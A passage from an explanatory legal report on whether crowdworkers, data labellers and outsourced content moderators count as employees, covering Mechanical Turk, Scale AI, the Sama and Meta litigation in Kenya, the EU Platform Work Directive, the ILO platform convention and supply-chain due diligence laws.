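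Amazon's best argument would have been that nobody had to accept a HIT. An employee who turned down most of the work her manager offered would normally lose her job, whereas a Mechanical Turk worker could ignore the site for a month and then return. The worker's best argument would have been that she could raise her earnings only by working longer or faster. Under the 2021 rule, this made her look more like an employee, since a business owner can also raise prices or hire help. Choosing requesters took some judgement, but it did not let her do either.

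The February proposal gave actual practice more weight than what a contract allows. This makes the contractor label in Amazon's agreement less important, but it could also weaken a worker's case. Amazon's right to close any account without notice, for example, would count for less if it rarely used that right. But a worker's freedom to decline HITs would also count for less if her approval rate had fallen below 95% and she had to take whatever work remained.

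An arbitrator could reasonably decide the case either way, though the stronger emphasis on control probably helps Amazon. The Department's rule does not bind courts, as JD Supra's *DOL Publishes Proposed Rule to Rescind the 2024 Biden-Era Independent Contractor Test* (2026) pointed out when the Department proposed it. Workers in India and other countries could not have claimed the federal minimum wage, because it does not apply to work done abroad.

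### California's ABC test

The new federal rule does not override state law, and California's test is much harder for a company to pass. Since 2020, a worker in California has generally counted as an employee unless the company that hired her proves all three of the following:

- A: she is free from the company's control, both under the contract and in practice;
- B: her work is outside the usual course of the company's business;
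- C: she has her own established trade or business doing the same kind of work.

A company that fails any part of the test loses. On part A, Amazon could again have argued that workers were free to choose their HITs, while the worker could have pointed to the detailed instructions and the threat of rejection.

Part B concerns whether the work was outside the company's usual business, so the result depends on which company the worker sued. An AI developer that needed labelled photographs to build its product would have had difficulty arguing that labelling was outside its usual business. A furniture shop that paid for a single survey would have had a stronger argument. Amazon could have argued that its business was running a marketplace, not labelling images, but the marketplace would have had nothing to sell without the workers.

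Part C would have been difficult for any of them to prove. Mechanical Turk workers could not take on requesters as private clients outside the site, and most had no labelling business elsewhere. A professional translator who did occasional translation HITs would have been an exception.

California exempts some work from the ABC test, including feedback on products, services or ideas that people give to a "data aggregator". An AI developer might use this exemption for people who rate a chatbot's answers. But the company must pay at least the equivalent of the minimum wage, which was $16.90 an hour in California in 2026, and must not penalise anyone for declining a request. Most HITs would have paid too little to qualify. Even when work qualifies, whether the worker is a contractor depends on an older test with many factors.

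A California worker would have had a better chance under state law than under federal law, but she would still have had to show that the company she was suing had hired her.

### An employee needs an employer

Suppose a worker completes 12,000 HITs in a year for 400 requesters, and each HIT pays 20 cents and takes three minutes. She earns $2,400 for 600 hours of work. At the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, she should have earned $4,350, or $1,950 more.

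If each requester was the worker's employer for the HITs it posted, the average requester owes her $4.88. She would have to identify 400 requesters, some known only by account names, and prove each claim separately. In most courts, the filing fee would be more than any one claim was worth.

She also spends 200 hours on unpaid work, such as searching for HITs. No requester asked her to do this, so it is hard to charge the time to any of them. If Amazon was her employer, she could argue that the extra hours count too, which would raise the shortfall to $3,400:

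800 hours × $7.25 − $2,400 = $3,400

This makes Amazon the obvious company to sue, but it could argue that the requesters set the pay and judged the work. A court can sometimes hold two companies responsible as joint employers, but it is unlikely to treat a requester who bought $6 of work as an employer.

### *Otey v. CrowdFlower*

In the best-known American case, workers avoided the problem by suing an intermediary, CrowdFlower. The San Francisco company split its clients' jobs into small tasks and distributed them through Mechanical Turk and other websites. It was therefore a requester on Mechanical Turk, but one that supplied a great deal of work on behalf of many clients.

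Christopher Otey, a worker in Oregon, sued CrowdFlower in a federal court in California in 2012, alleging that it had misclassified him and paid him less than the minimum wage. In 2013 the court let the case proceed as a collective action, so other workers could be notified of the claim and join it. At that stage Otey had to show only that the workers were in a similar position, so the ruling did not establish that they were employees.

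The parties later settled for $585,507, after the judge rejected an earlier version of the deal. The court never decided whether the workers were employees, so later claimants cannot cite the case as precedent on that point. The case shows that a claim over very small sums can be worth bringing when one company has bought enough of the work and the workers can sue together.

### The German crowdworker ruling

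Germany's Federal Labour Court decided the question on 1 December 2020. The worker used an app to find small jobs checking how shops and petrol stations displayed products, which he did by taking photographs and answering questions about them. Under his agreement with the company that ran the app, he did not have to accept any job, and the company did not have to offer one. Once he accepted a job, he usually had two hours to finish it and had to follow detailed instructions.

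A platform worker completed 2,978 jobs in 11 months. In February 2018, the company told him it would offer him no more work. He sued, and two courts in Munich rejected his claim that he was an employee.

The Federal Labour Court overturned that part of the decision. Under German law, an employee works under someone else's direction and in a position of personal dependence, and what happens in practice outweighs the name of the contract. The judges accepted that he could refuse any individual job, but they looked at the app's incentives as a whole. Completing jobs earned him points towards a higher level, which let him hold several jobs at once. He could then combine them into an efficient route and earn a reasonable hourly income. In the court's view, this system encouraged him to keep accepting simple, closely specified jobs that he had to do in person.

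The worker's victory was limited. The court held that a precautionary dismissal notice had validly ended his employment in 2019. It also sent the dispute about back pay to a lower court, because being an employee did not automatically entitle him to the fees he had agreed as a contractor. He could instead claim the usual wage for such work, which might be lower.

The reasoning fits some features of Mechanical Turk. Workers did simple tasks personally, under a requester's instructions, and a long record of approvals gave them access to better-paid HITs. But the German company offered all the jobs itself and was the only possible employer. A court applying the same reasoning to Mechanical Turk would still have had to decide whether to consider the powers of Amazon and the requesters together.

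### Suits against Scale AI and Surge AI

Managed platforms make the employer easier to identify, because one company recruits, trains and pays the workers. Contractors have brought several claims on this basis in California.

In December 2024, Steve McKinney sued Scale AI, alleging that it had misclassified people working through its Outlier platform and underpaid them. Amber Rogowicz, another former worker, filed a similar suit in January 2025, alleging pay below the state minimum wage. Later that month, a separate group of workers alleged that Scale had exposed them to disturbing material without adequate protection, and linked this to their status as contractors. Scale denied breaking the law.

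In May 2025, a worker sued Surge AI, which recruits through a site called DataAnnotation. The complaint alleged that Surge had misclassified its workers and failed to pay them for training required before starting projects.

The Department of Labor also investigated whether Scale had complied with federal wage law, but dropped the investigation in May 2025. That decision does not settle private lawsuits, particularly those brought under California's stricter test for employment status. At that time, no court had ruled on whether Scale's or Surge's contractors were employees, and the workers' claims about how the companies treated them were still unproven.

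If the facts are as the workers described, their cases are stronger than a Mechanical Turk worker's would have been. Under part B, a company that sells training data will find it hard to prove that producing such data is outside its usual business. Compulsory training and close supervision also weaken its position on part A. Its main defence on that part would be that workers choose when to work and can decline projects.

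### The EU Platform Work Directive

An American worker usually has to start a lawsuit before anyone examines her employment status. The European Union tried to make such a review easier to get with its 2024 Platform Work Directive (2024/2831). A directive sets out what member states' laws must achieve, and each state then has to write its own law, a step called transposition.

The directive creates a "rebuttable presumption" of employment. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the worker counts as an employee unless the platform proves otherwise (Thoughts of European, *Zero for 27*, 2026). The worker still has to produce some facts, and each country's law determines what counts as direction and control. The European Commission's original draft listed five signs of control, any two of which would have triggered the presumption, but the final text dropped the list.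 A crowdworker who can refuse every task may therefore benefit from the presumption in one country but not in another.

The rules on automated management also cover self-employed people. Platforms must tell workers about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about their work, and may not process data about their emotional or psychological state. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must reply within two weeks if the worker asks for a review. Under these rules, workers affected by the mass suspensions on Mechanical Turk in 2024 would at least have had a deadline by which the platform had to reply.

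These rules fit rejected HITs less well, because they cover decisions that the platform makes with automated systems. If a requester's own software compared three answers and rejected one, the platform could argue that it had not made the decision. The worker would still lose the payment but might have no right to a human review.

Article 3 covers workers whom a platform engages through a subcontractor or other intermediary, as in the voice-assistant project that Tubaro and colleagues traced through companies in China, Spain and Italy. States must give these workers the same level of protection as those who contract directly with the platform. Where appropriate, states should make the platform and the subcontractor jointly liable, so that a worker can claim the full amount from either.

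The directive applies to work done in the EU, even if the platform is based elsewhere. It therefore covers a worker in France who labels images for an American platform, but not a worker in Kenya who does the same task for a German one. Platforms must also declare work in the country where people do it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

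#### Who met the deadline

States had until 2 December 2026 to transpose the directive. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian summary of reporting by EUobserver. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), published a day before the deadline, lists the same countries except Lithuania. Four is the better figure because EUobserver published its count after the deadline.

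Of the other 23 states, about ten had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) recounts that in Germany, the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, had to ask the government for a draft bill. Unions also warned that some countries planned to weaken their existing labour laws, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026).

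Workers normally cannot use a directive to sue a private company until their country has written it into national law. National courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but a German crowdworker still has to rely mainly on the reasoning of the 2020 ruling.

### The ILO convention and work across borders

In June 2026, the International Labour Conference, the annual assembly of the ILO, adopted the first binding international standard devoted to platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions (De Stefano, 2026, *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*). Vogt, who chairs a network of trade-union lawyers, notes that the United States and New Zealand were the only governments to vote against it.

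The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers both online tasks and work such as deliveries, and applies to employees and the self-employed. It binds only countries that ratify it and comes into force twelve months after the second ratification, so it cannot apply anywhere before June 2027.

Suppose a self-employed worker in Nairobi labels photographs for a client in Berlin, through a platform based in California. If Kenya had ratified the convention, it would have to do the following for her:

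- make sure that her legal status depended mainly on the facts of her work;
- make sure that she received any money due to her in full and on time, by a lawful method of payment;
- require the platform to tell her about automated systems that monitor her or affect her access to work;
- give her access, on request, to a written explanation if such a system made a significant decision against her, and to a review if it withheld her pay or suspended her account.

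Platforms would need "appropriate human involvement" in these explanations and reviews. Both De Stefano and Vogt argue that a person must therefore be able to change the result.

The convention would require a minimum wage only for employees in countries that have one, and would ask governments to "give consideration" to extending it to other workers. Vogt calls this limited wage protection the major compromise in the text. The convention also does not require a presumption of employment, but Vogt thinks the duty to classify workers correctly strongly supports one.

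It also contains little about the client in Berlin. The duties fall on governments, which then have to regulate platforms and intermediaries. If the client's staff checked and rejected the worker's labels, the right to a review of automated decisions would probably not help her, much as under the EU directive.

#### Which country's law applies

Mechanical Turk applied the law of Washington State to every worker. Under Article 19 of the convention, the law of the country where the work is done should "preferably" apply, so Kenyan law would preferably apply to work done in Kenya. But the article also lets national laws and international agreements provide otherwise, and refers to "taking into account the contractual arrangements".

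A platform could use those last words to defend a contract clause that applies American law. De Stefano reads them more narrowly, because Article 21 requires that workers have easy access to effective remedies. A worker with a $50 claim does not have easy access if she must pursue it under foreign law on another continent.

This is a sensible reading of the two articles together, but courts may not adopt it. De Stefano assisted the Workers' Group during the negotiations and presents the reading as a personal view. Employers' and workers' representatives also negotiated the wording of Article 19 in private, so judges will find little on record about what they meant.

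Enforcement would be a problem even under the favourable reading. Kenya would have to apply the convention to people working in its territory and platforms operating there, but it might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in the country. The ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work in the platform* notes that a resolution adopted alongside the convention stresses cooperation between states. Such cooperation would be most useful if both the worker's country and the platform's had ratified the convention. Many data-work platforms are American, and the US government's vote makes early ratification there unlikely.

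A ratifying country could also exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers if including them raised substantial special problems. It would have to consult unions, employers and platform workers' organisations where they exist, and explain the exclusion to the ILO. A government that found online work too difficult to police might try to use this exception, although critics could object that online work as a whole is too broad to count as a limited category.

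### The case against reclassification

Business groups argue that clear rules for contractors create work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which lobbies for American companies, welcomed the new federal rule because it expects the rule to lead employers to hire contractors "with confidence". Opponents of reclassification fear that workers would lose flexibility, there would be fewer openings and some work would move abroad.

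There is good evidence that some people value flexibility highly. Mas and Pallais (2017), in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, offered applicants for American call-centre jobs different combinations of pay and conditions. On average, applicants would have given up 20% of their wages to avoid a schedule that the employer set at short notice, and 8% to be able to work from home. Most would have given up nothing to choose their own hours, but a minority valued that choice highly.

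For the average applicant, these amounts are too small to justify typical pay on Mechanical Turk. Taking 28% off the federal minimum wage leaves $5.22 an hour, well above the median of about $2 in the logs that Hara and colleagues analysed. But the applicants were looking for a regular job, so the figures may understate how much the carers and disabled people on the site valued flexibility.

Employment law also allows a company to let employees choose when they work, and the German court found an employment relationship even though the worker could refuse every job. But a company that owes the minimum wage for every hour has a reason to control those hours. It might limit how many people could log in at once, or remove anyone who worked slowly. People with disabilities could be among the first to lose access.

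The evidence on lost work opportunities is less certain. In *Assessing the Impact of Worker Reclassification*, Palagashvili and colleagues (2024) estimate that after California put the ABC test into statute, self-employment fell by 10.5% in the affected occupations and overall employment by 4.4%. This suggests that companies did not simply turn their contractors into employees. The study's publisher, the Mercatus Center, generally favours lighter regulation. The law took effect only about two months before the pandemic disrupted the same labour market, so its separate effect is hard to measure. The study did not look specifically at crowdwork.

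Reclassification would have raised prices on Mechanical Turk. Requesters paid $3.48, including Amazon's basic fee, for an hour of work that earned the worker $2.90. At the minimum wage, the same hour would have cost them $8.70 before payroll taxes. Some would have bought fewer labels or used software instead. But OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, including supervision, so at least some buyers of data work can afford more than $8.70.

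The risk that work will move abroad depends on the task. A company can send photographs of salads to almost any country, but it needs people from Bavaria to record Bavarian accents. Because the EU directive covers only work done in the EU, it gives platforms some reason to recruit elsewhere for tasks that anyone can do. The ILO convention could reduce that incentive if many countries ratified it, though it would not equalise wages.

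Governments can also give contractors some protections without making them employees, as both the directive and the convention do for automated decisions. Giving a written reason for a suspension costs a platform far less than paying a minimum wage and does not affect anyone's hours, but these rights would not have raised a wage of $2.90.

Reclassification can also change who the employer is. Bronowicka and Kocher describe how riders in German food delivery can be employed by a small subcontractor instead of the platform whose app they use. The Bundesrat has suggested requiring delivery platforms to employ riders directly, which Bronowicka and Kocher support. If data-work platforms responded to reclassification by using subcontractors, their workers would gain employment contracts but could end up in the same position as a vendor's staff, with an employer that has little money and a client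 that denies responsibility.

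## Legal claims along the outsourcing chain

An employee of an outsourcing firm has a contract that names the firm as her employer, so she does not have to prove that she has one. A labour court can order the firm to pay her. The dispute is over whether the firm's client is responsible as well.

A claim against the client matters most when the vendor is in liquidation, like Sama, or can't fix the problem. Even a rich vendor can't give moderators more time for each video if the client's software sets the limit. Workers who sue the client usually try to show that such requirements amounted to control over their work.

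### Routes to the client

If a court decides that the client and the vendor were joint employers, the client can owe the worker the same things as the vendor, such as unpaid wages or notice pay. The worker has to show that the client controlled how she worked, for example by deciding when she took her breaks. Returning a batch of bad labels isn't this kind of control, because the client is only checking the product.

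A worker can bring a negligence claim against a client that is not their employer. The worker argues that the client could foresee the harm, had enough control to prevent it and failed to take reasonable care. Such claims suit psychological injuries better than unpaid overtime. In 2018 Selena Scola, who had moderated Facebook posts in California for a staffing company, sued Facebook over post-traumatic stress. Facebook settled in 2020 for $52 million, without admitting wrongdoing. The deal covered more than 10,000 moderators who had worked for its vendors in four American states, an average of less than $5,200 each before legal fees. Facebook also agreed to make vendors provide licensed counsellors, and to give moderators tools such as videos that start with the sound off. The settlement set no precedent, but Facebook paid without a court having to decide who the moderators' employer was.

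Some constitutions offer a third route. Kenya's Bill of Rights binds private companies as well as the state and includes a right to fair labour practices. A moderator can therefore argue that a client violated her rights even though she had no contract with the client.

Supply-chain due diligence laws require large companies to look for abuses at their suppliers before anyone sues. A regulator or court can order a company to do this properly. Whether an injured worker can also claim damages depends on the country.

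### Daniel Motaung's petition

Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and two Meta companies in Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court in May 2022. He sued on behalf of himself and Sama's other Facebook moderators. According to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, he alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union-busting.

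The two Meta companies, one headquartered in California and the other in Dublin, asked the court to remove them from the case. They argued that neither did business in Kenya, that the Kenyan constitution could not bind them, and that Sama had accepted full responsibility as Motaung's employer. These arguments appear in the appeal judgment, *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), published by Kenya Law. If Meta had won, Sama would have been the only defendant, and the court would never have examined how much control Meta had over the work.

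Motaung's lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, replied that Facebook earned money from millions of Kenyan users and that Meta paid Kenya's tax on digital services. The alleged violations had also taken place in Nairobi, where Sama had brought Motaung to work.

Sama argued that Motaung could not sue because he was a foreigner living outside Kenya, that he could not represent unnamed colleagues, and that it had dismissed him lawfully.

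In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from Motaung's case. The decision was narrow and procedural. Motaung had needed the court's permission to serve legal papers on a company abroad, and the judge let him apply for it instead of dismissing the case. He received permission in January 2024, 20 months after filing the case.

### The mass redundancy case

In January 2023 Sama told its Facebook moderators, about 260 people, that it was leaving content moderation and would make them redundant. A first group sued in March, and more than 180 moderators eventually joined the case against Meta, Sama and Majorel, the vendor that was taking over the work.

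The Sama moderators alleged that their redundancy was a sham, in retaliation for Motaung's petition, and that Meta had told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama. They wanted their jobs back, compensation and a ruling that their non-disclosure agreements were invalid. They also alleged pay discrimination, because moderators in Europe and the United States earned $18 to $20 an hour, compared with about $2.20 in Kenya.

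On 2 June 2023 Justice Byram Ongaya ruled on what should happen until the trial. His ruling, *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (Kenya Law, 2023), went much further than Gakeri's because it treated Meta as the moderators' employer and Sama as Meta's agent.

The judge relied mainly on evidence about Meta's moderation software, and Sama agreed that the job could only be done through it. The software sent each moderator posts to review, called "tickets", one after another. It supplied the rules and scored speed and accuracy, and these scores affected pay. It also recorded time away from the screen, including bathroom trips.

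One moderator, Mahlet Yilma Lemma, said she had to average no more than 60 seconds a ticket and get through 500 to 1,000 items a day. At 1,000 items, an eight-hour shift without breaks would allow 29 seconds for each.

Ongaya also relied on Kenya's legal definition of an employer, which includes an employer's agents and managers, and on an English case in which the worker's pay came through a third party. He stopped the redundancies, extended contracts that were about to expire and ordered Meta and Sama to provide proper psychiatric care. He also barred Meta from using Majorel to replace the moderators unless they kept their jobs on terms at least as good.

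On employment, the companies mainly replied that Sama had written contracts with the moderators and admitted being their employer. Majorel's lawyer argued that a court need not infer a second, unwritten contract when someone already accepts being the employer. Majorel also said that it chose its own recruits and that the order kept it from working in 25 other African countries. These arguments are in the second appeal judgment, Kenya Law's *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024).

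Outside court, Sama said it had always followed Kenyan law and provided mental health services, while Meta said it required its partners to offer industry-leading conditions, according to SowetanLIVE (2023).

In August 2023 the two sides began settlement talks, with former chief justice Willy Mutunga due to mediate. The talks failed, and Mutemi accused the companies of stalling. The moderators then asked the court to punish Meta for not paying their wages under the interim orders. In December Justice Mathews Nduma Nderi found that Meta had not "deliberately and contemptuously" disobeyed, according to Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023).

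### What the Court of Appeal decided

On 20 September 2024 the same three appeal judges issued two judgments, one mostly good for the moderators and the other bad.

In the first ruling, the judges dismissed Meta's attempts to leave both cases. Meta's objection depended on whether it did business in Kenya, whether the alleged violations happened there and whether it had employed the moderators. The judges held that the trial court could settle these factual questions only after hearing evidence.

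In the second, the judges set aside Ongaya's ruling "in its entirety". At that early stage he should have asked only whether the moderators had a strong enough case, whether they faced harm that money could not repair, and which side would suffer more from an order. Instead, the judges wrote, he had in effect issued a final judgment before a trial. They noted an allegation that the moderators had supplied only one medical report, a diagnosis of insomnia, to support the order for psychiatric care.

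The moderators can therefore pursue Meta in a Kenyan court, but no ruling now in force holds that Meta was their employer. Nothias (2026) reports the "true employer" finding without mentioning that the Court of Appeal had set it aside.

The moderators also lost their temporary protection. In the first judgment, the judges approved extending earlier orders that preserved the moderators' jobs until the court ruled on their request for an injunction. In the second, the judges dismissed that request, so the earlier orders no longer applied.

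### From the appeals to late 2026

The next important decisions took more than a year. The court was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings, according to Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026). In April it ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, to appear for cross-examination, according to Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). O'Hanlon had said in writing that Meta was not involved in hiring or dismissing moderators and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. The moderators dispute both claims.

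The court also summoned people who had given written evidence for Sama, and refused Sama's request to dismiss an amended version of Motaung's petition. The two cases now run together. They still had no hearing date in April, almost four years after Motaung filed.

The testimony about surveillance could be decisive. If Meta's software only delivered posts and collected decisions, Meta can present it as a tool that a customer lent to its supplier. But if Meta's staff used the software to watch individual moderators and influence their pay, Sama looks more like a manager working on Meta's behalf.

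As a fallback for the moderators, Mutemi argues that a company that controls people can violate their constitutional rights without having a contract with them. She cites an earlier Kenyan decision that a company supervising outsourced workers cannot escape liability when the work harms them. Meta's lawyers cite another decision, that the employment court cannot hear disputes outside an employment relationship. If the court accepts Meta's argument, the moderators may have to prove an employment relationship even to win their human rights claims.

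A newer case is more directly about AI. In August 2026, 30 former Sama workers sued Sama and Meta (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). One described transcribing, labelling and checking images and audio, and several of the claims concern footage from Meta's smart glasses. The workers allege that the companies made them view sexual and violent material that was not in their job descriptions, silenced them with non-disclosure agreements and made them redundant after news of the project leaked.

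They reportedly want 3.6 billion shillings, or 100 million each, although 30 awards of that size would come to 3 billion. Either amount is ambitious compared with other claims and awards. In the redundancy case, the moderators asked for 1 million shillings each, according to Majorel's lawyer. Ongaya's ruling mentions Kenyan awards of 1.5 to 2 million shillings for torture and unlawful detention.

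In November 2026, The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights organisation, called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

### The Kenyan outsourcing bill

Two months after the Court of Appeal's judgments, Senate majority leader Aaron Cheruiyot was defending a bill that would amend several business laws and included a clause on outsourcing firms. Reporters and unions understood the bill as a way to stop workers from suing technology companies.

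Under the wording quoted by Tech in Africa, an outsourcing company "shall be liable for any claims made by an employee" about the employment contract. It could not defend itself by arguing that someone else benefited from the employee's work.

Read alone, this provision does not protect clients. The vendor was already liable, and the provision only confirms that and removes one possible excuse. It would shield a company like Meta only if courts took it to mean that the vendor alone was liable, or if another provision said so. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* links the bill to the September 2024 judgment, which it describes as allowing workers to sue outsourcing firms in Kenya. But the judgment mattered because it kept Meta in the case, since nobody doubted that workers could sue Sama in Kenya.

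Cheruiyot argued that the bill would attract investment and that Kenyan labour law would still apply, according to The Standard's *Outrage over proposed law to gag tech workers*. The Kenya Union of Gig Workers opposed the bill, and a commercial lawyer warned that its strict liability might put off large outsourcing firms.

The Senate passed the bill. In September 2025, a group of 35 technology workers was asking a court to stop the National Assembly from considering it, arguing that the Senate had not consulted the public. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, they said the president had promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. They also said the majority leader had confirmed that technology companies were threatening to withdraw investments unless the bill passed. In the last reported step, the court set a hearing for 14 October 2025.

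Kenya's president signed the Business Laws (Amendment) Act 2024 that December, but it appears to come from a different bill than the one on outsourcing. EY's *Kenya enacts Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2025) lists changes to laws on banking and product standards, among others, and the outsourcing bill was still before parliament nine months later.

The government wants these outsourcing jobs, and Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, a commentary on a separate lawsuit, that this has effectively put it on Meta's side. Sama blamed lawsuits for its collapse, which seems to support the view that lawsuits lead to job losses. Kamau (2026) notes in *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator* that the layoffs followed years of litigation.

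But Meta cut outsourced work in other countries too, so Sama might have lost the contract anyway. The company's liquidation also shows the weakness of making only the vendor liable. A compromise would be to make the client pay wages and severance only when the vendor can't. This would cost reliable clients little, but it wouldn't cover injuries caused by the client's own instructions.

### Google and the YouTube Music workers

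American labour law has a more detailed test of joint employment, which workers have used against Google. In April 2023, workers in Austin, Texas, who prepared and checked content for YouTube Music voted 41 to 0 to unionise. The outsourcing firm Cognizant employed them, but they wanted to negotiate with Google too.

The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees union elections, had to decide whether Google was a joint employer. Under the Board's 2020 rule, a company is a joint employer only if it has "substantial direct and immediate control" over at least one essential condition of employment, which can be pay, benefits, hours, hiring, dismissal, discipline, supervision or direction. Assigning tasks to individual employees can be enough, but describing the work or setting a project deadline is not.

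A regional director of the Board found that Google had enough control, including over supervision, benefits and hours. The Board agreed, and in January 2024 it ruled that Google and Cognizant had broken the law by refusing to bargain.

Cognizant's contract with Google ended within weeks, and the workers lost their jobs before any negotiations took place. In January 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., threw out the bargaining order because there was no longer anything to bargain over. The court did not decide whether Google had been a joint employer.

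The test would separate two kinds of data work fairly clearly. A carmaker that sends a vendor 100,000 street photographs and asks for 95% accuracy is describing a project. On the evidence before Justice Ongaya, Meta's software assigned individual posts to individual moderators and timed their work. That is much closer to direction and supervision. A Kenyan judge would not apply the American rule, but the distinction is useful in any country where control matters to a legal claim.

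In 2023 the Board adopted a broader rule under which indirect control, or a right to control that the client never used, could be enough. A federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2024, before it took effect.

### Due diligence in France and the EU

France's 2017 duty of vigilance law requires large companies to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm to human rights, health and safety, and the environment, whether or not they employ the people affected. The plan must cover their subsidiaries, and the subcontractors and suppliers with which they have an established relationship.

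Suppose a French telecoms group covered by France's duty of vigilance law buys labelled voice recordings from a firm in Madagascar. It needs a vigilance plan for identifying risks there, such as late wages, and checking the supplier regularly. It also has to act on the problems it finds, give people a way to report abuses, and monitor whether its measures work. If the plan is inadequate, a union or other interested party can give the company formal notice and, after three months, ask a court to order improvements. An injured worker can claim damages, but has to prove that proper vigilance would have prevented the harm. This is hard to prove from Madagascar because most of the evidence is in the company's files in France.

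The first judgment to enforce the law shows the law's limits. In December 2023, after a union complained about undocumented workers in the delivery chain, a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to map its risks more precisely and assess its subcontractors based on those risks, but declined to impose the specific measures the union had asked for. An appeal court upheld the decision in 2025.

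The EU adopted a due diligence directive in 2024 and weakened it in February 2026, before it had applied to any company. The amended version still requires companies to identify, prevent and end serious abuses in their supply chains, starting where these are most likely and most severe. Companies may have to change their purchasing practices, so an AI developer might need to pay a vendor more or allow it more time. The protected rights include a living wage for employees and an adequate living income for the self-employed, so the directive can cover crowdworkers as well as vendors' staff.

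The amendments removed the EU-wide rule that would have made companies liable for damages and left liability to national law. They also capped the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover and required companies to review their measures every five years instead of every year. Member states have until July 2028 to transpose the directive, and companies must comply from July 2029.

| | French law | EU directive as amended |
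|---|---|---|
| Companies based there | At least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, for two years running | More than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover |
| Companies based elsewhere | Only through a French subsidiary that meets the threshold itself | More than €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU, whatever the number of employees |
| Damages for workers | Possible under French civil law | Depends on national law |

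Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta earn enough in Europe for the directive to cover them. It will also cover OpenAI and Anthropic if their EU sales pass €1.5 billion, which seems likely by 2029. Mistral, the best-known French AI developer, has far too few employees for either law.

Most specialist vendors are also too small to be covered. TaskUs has enough staff, but as an American company it would be judged on its EU turnover, and even its worldwide revenue is below the €1.5 billion threshold. A client's due diligence can still cover a small vendor if the client is large enough.

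People who worked on Meta's projects at Sama counted as Sama's employees, not Meta's. A European AI developer that outsources all of its data work therefore keeps its own headcount down, and may stay below the directive's employee threshold, and so outside the directive, however much it earns. An American competitor with the same sales in Europe would be covered.

The French law already applies to Teleperformance, a French outsourcing group with hundreds of thousands of employees. The company is connected with the Kenyan litigation through Majorel, which it bought in November 2023. In 2019 the legal charity Sherpa and the union federation UNI Global Union gave Teleperformance formal notice that its vigilance plan was inadequate. In 2022 the company signed a global agreement with UNI on the right to organise. Other pressure was also growing, so the notice was probably not the only reason.

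### Audits, certificates and codes of conduct

Fairwork's assessments of Sama produced the best-documented improvements from any voluntary scheme in data work. Workers benefited financially from the changes to basic pay, overtime and sick leave, though Sama did not keep all of its promises. Pidoux and colleagues argue that continuing lawsuits and protests show that the deeper problems remained.

Fairwork also depended on Sama's cooperation, because it could publish a low score but could not enter the offices when Sama refused. The improvements were changes to Sama's own policies, so they did not carry over to whichever vendor took over the work. Workers lost them along with their jobs when Meta ended its contract.

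Company-wide certification seems to have achieved less. Sama held B Corp certification, which is for businesses that meet certain social and environmental standards, when it took on the OpenAI project and while it used very short contracts. An assessment of a whole company can easily miss what happens on one confidential project with three dozen people.

Clients have more power than auditors to change how vendors treat workers, because clients can include better conditions in the price they pay. Pidoux and colleagues note that outsourcing firms appear able to improve conditions when clients demand it. In 2019 Google announced that its American suppliers would have to pay staff working on its projects at least $15 an hour and provide health insurance. The rule left out many part-time workers, including people who rated search results through Appen. After a union campaign, these raters' pay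 rose in 2023 to between $14 and $14.50 an hour, still below Google's minimum.

Google's standards then became a legal risk, because in the YouTube Music case its control over benefits counted as evidence that it was a joint employer. In 2024 Google dropped the pay and benefits requirements, saying it was not, and never had been, the employer of its suppliers' staff.

Meta faces a similar difficulty in Kenya. It says it requires good conditions from its partners, which helps it answer the charge of neglect, but the moderators can use that statement to argue that Meta had a say in those conditions. A client that fears this argument has a reason to require less of its partners. Lawmakers could remove that reason by specifying that requiring minimum standards for pay, health and safety does not by itself make a client an employer, while still treating control over individual workers as evidence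 that it is one.

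## How many people do this work

Nobody has counted the world's data workers, so laws on platform work and outsourcing could affect tens of thousands or many millions. Researchers have tried hardest to count workers on Mechanical Turk, but even there their estimates range from about 7,300 to more than 250,000.

### Registered, active and reachable workers

In 2011, Amazon reported that Mechanical Turk had "more than 500,000 workers from 190 countries". Silberman and Irani, in *Operating an employer reputation system*, also cite three much lower figures from outside Amazon: about 50,000 "active" workers, 1,000 to 10,000 "full-time equivalents", and about 7,300 "reachable" workers.

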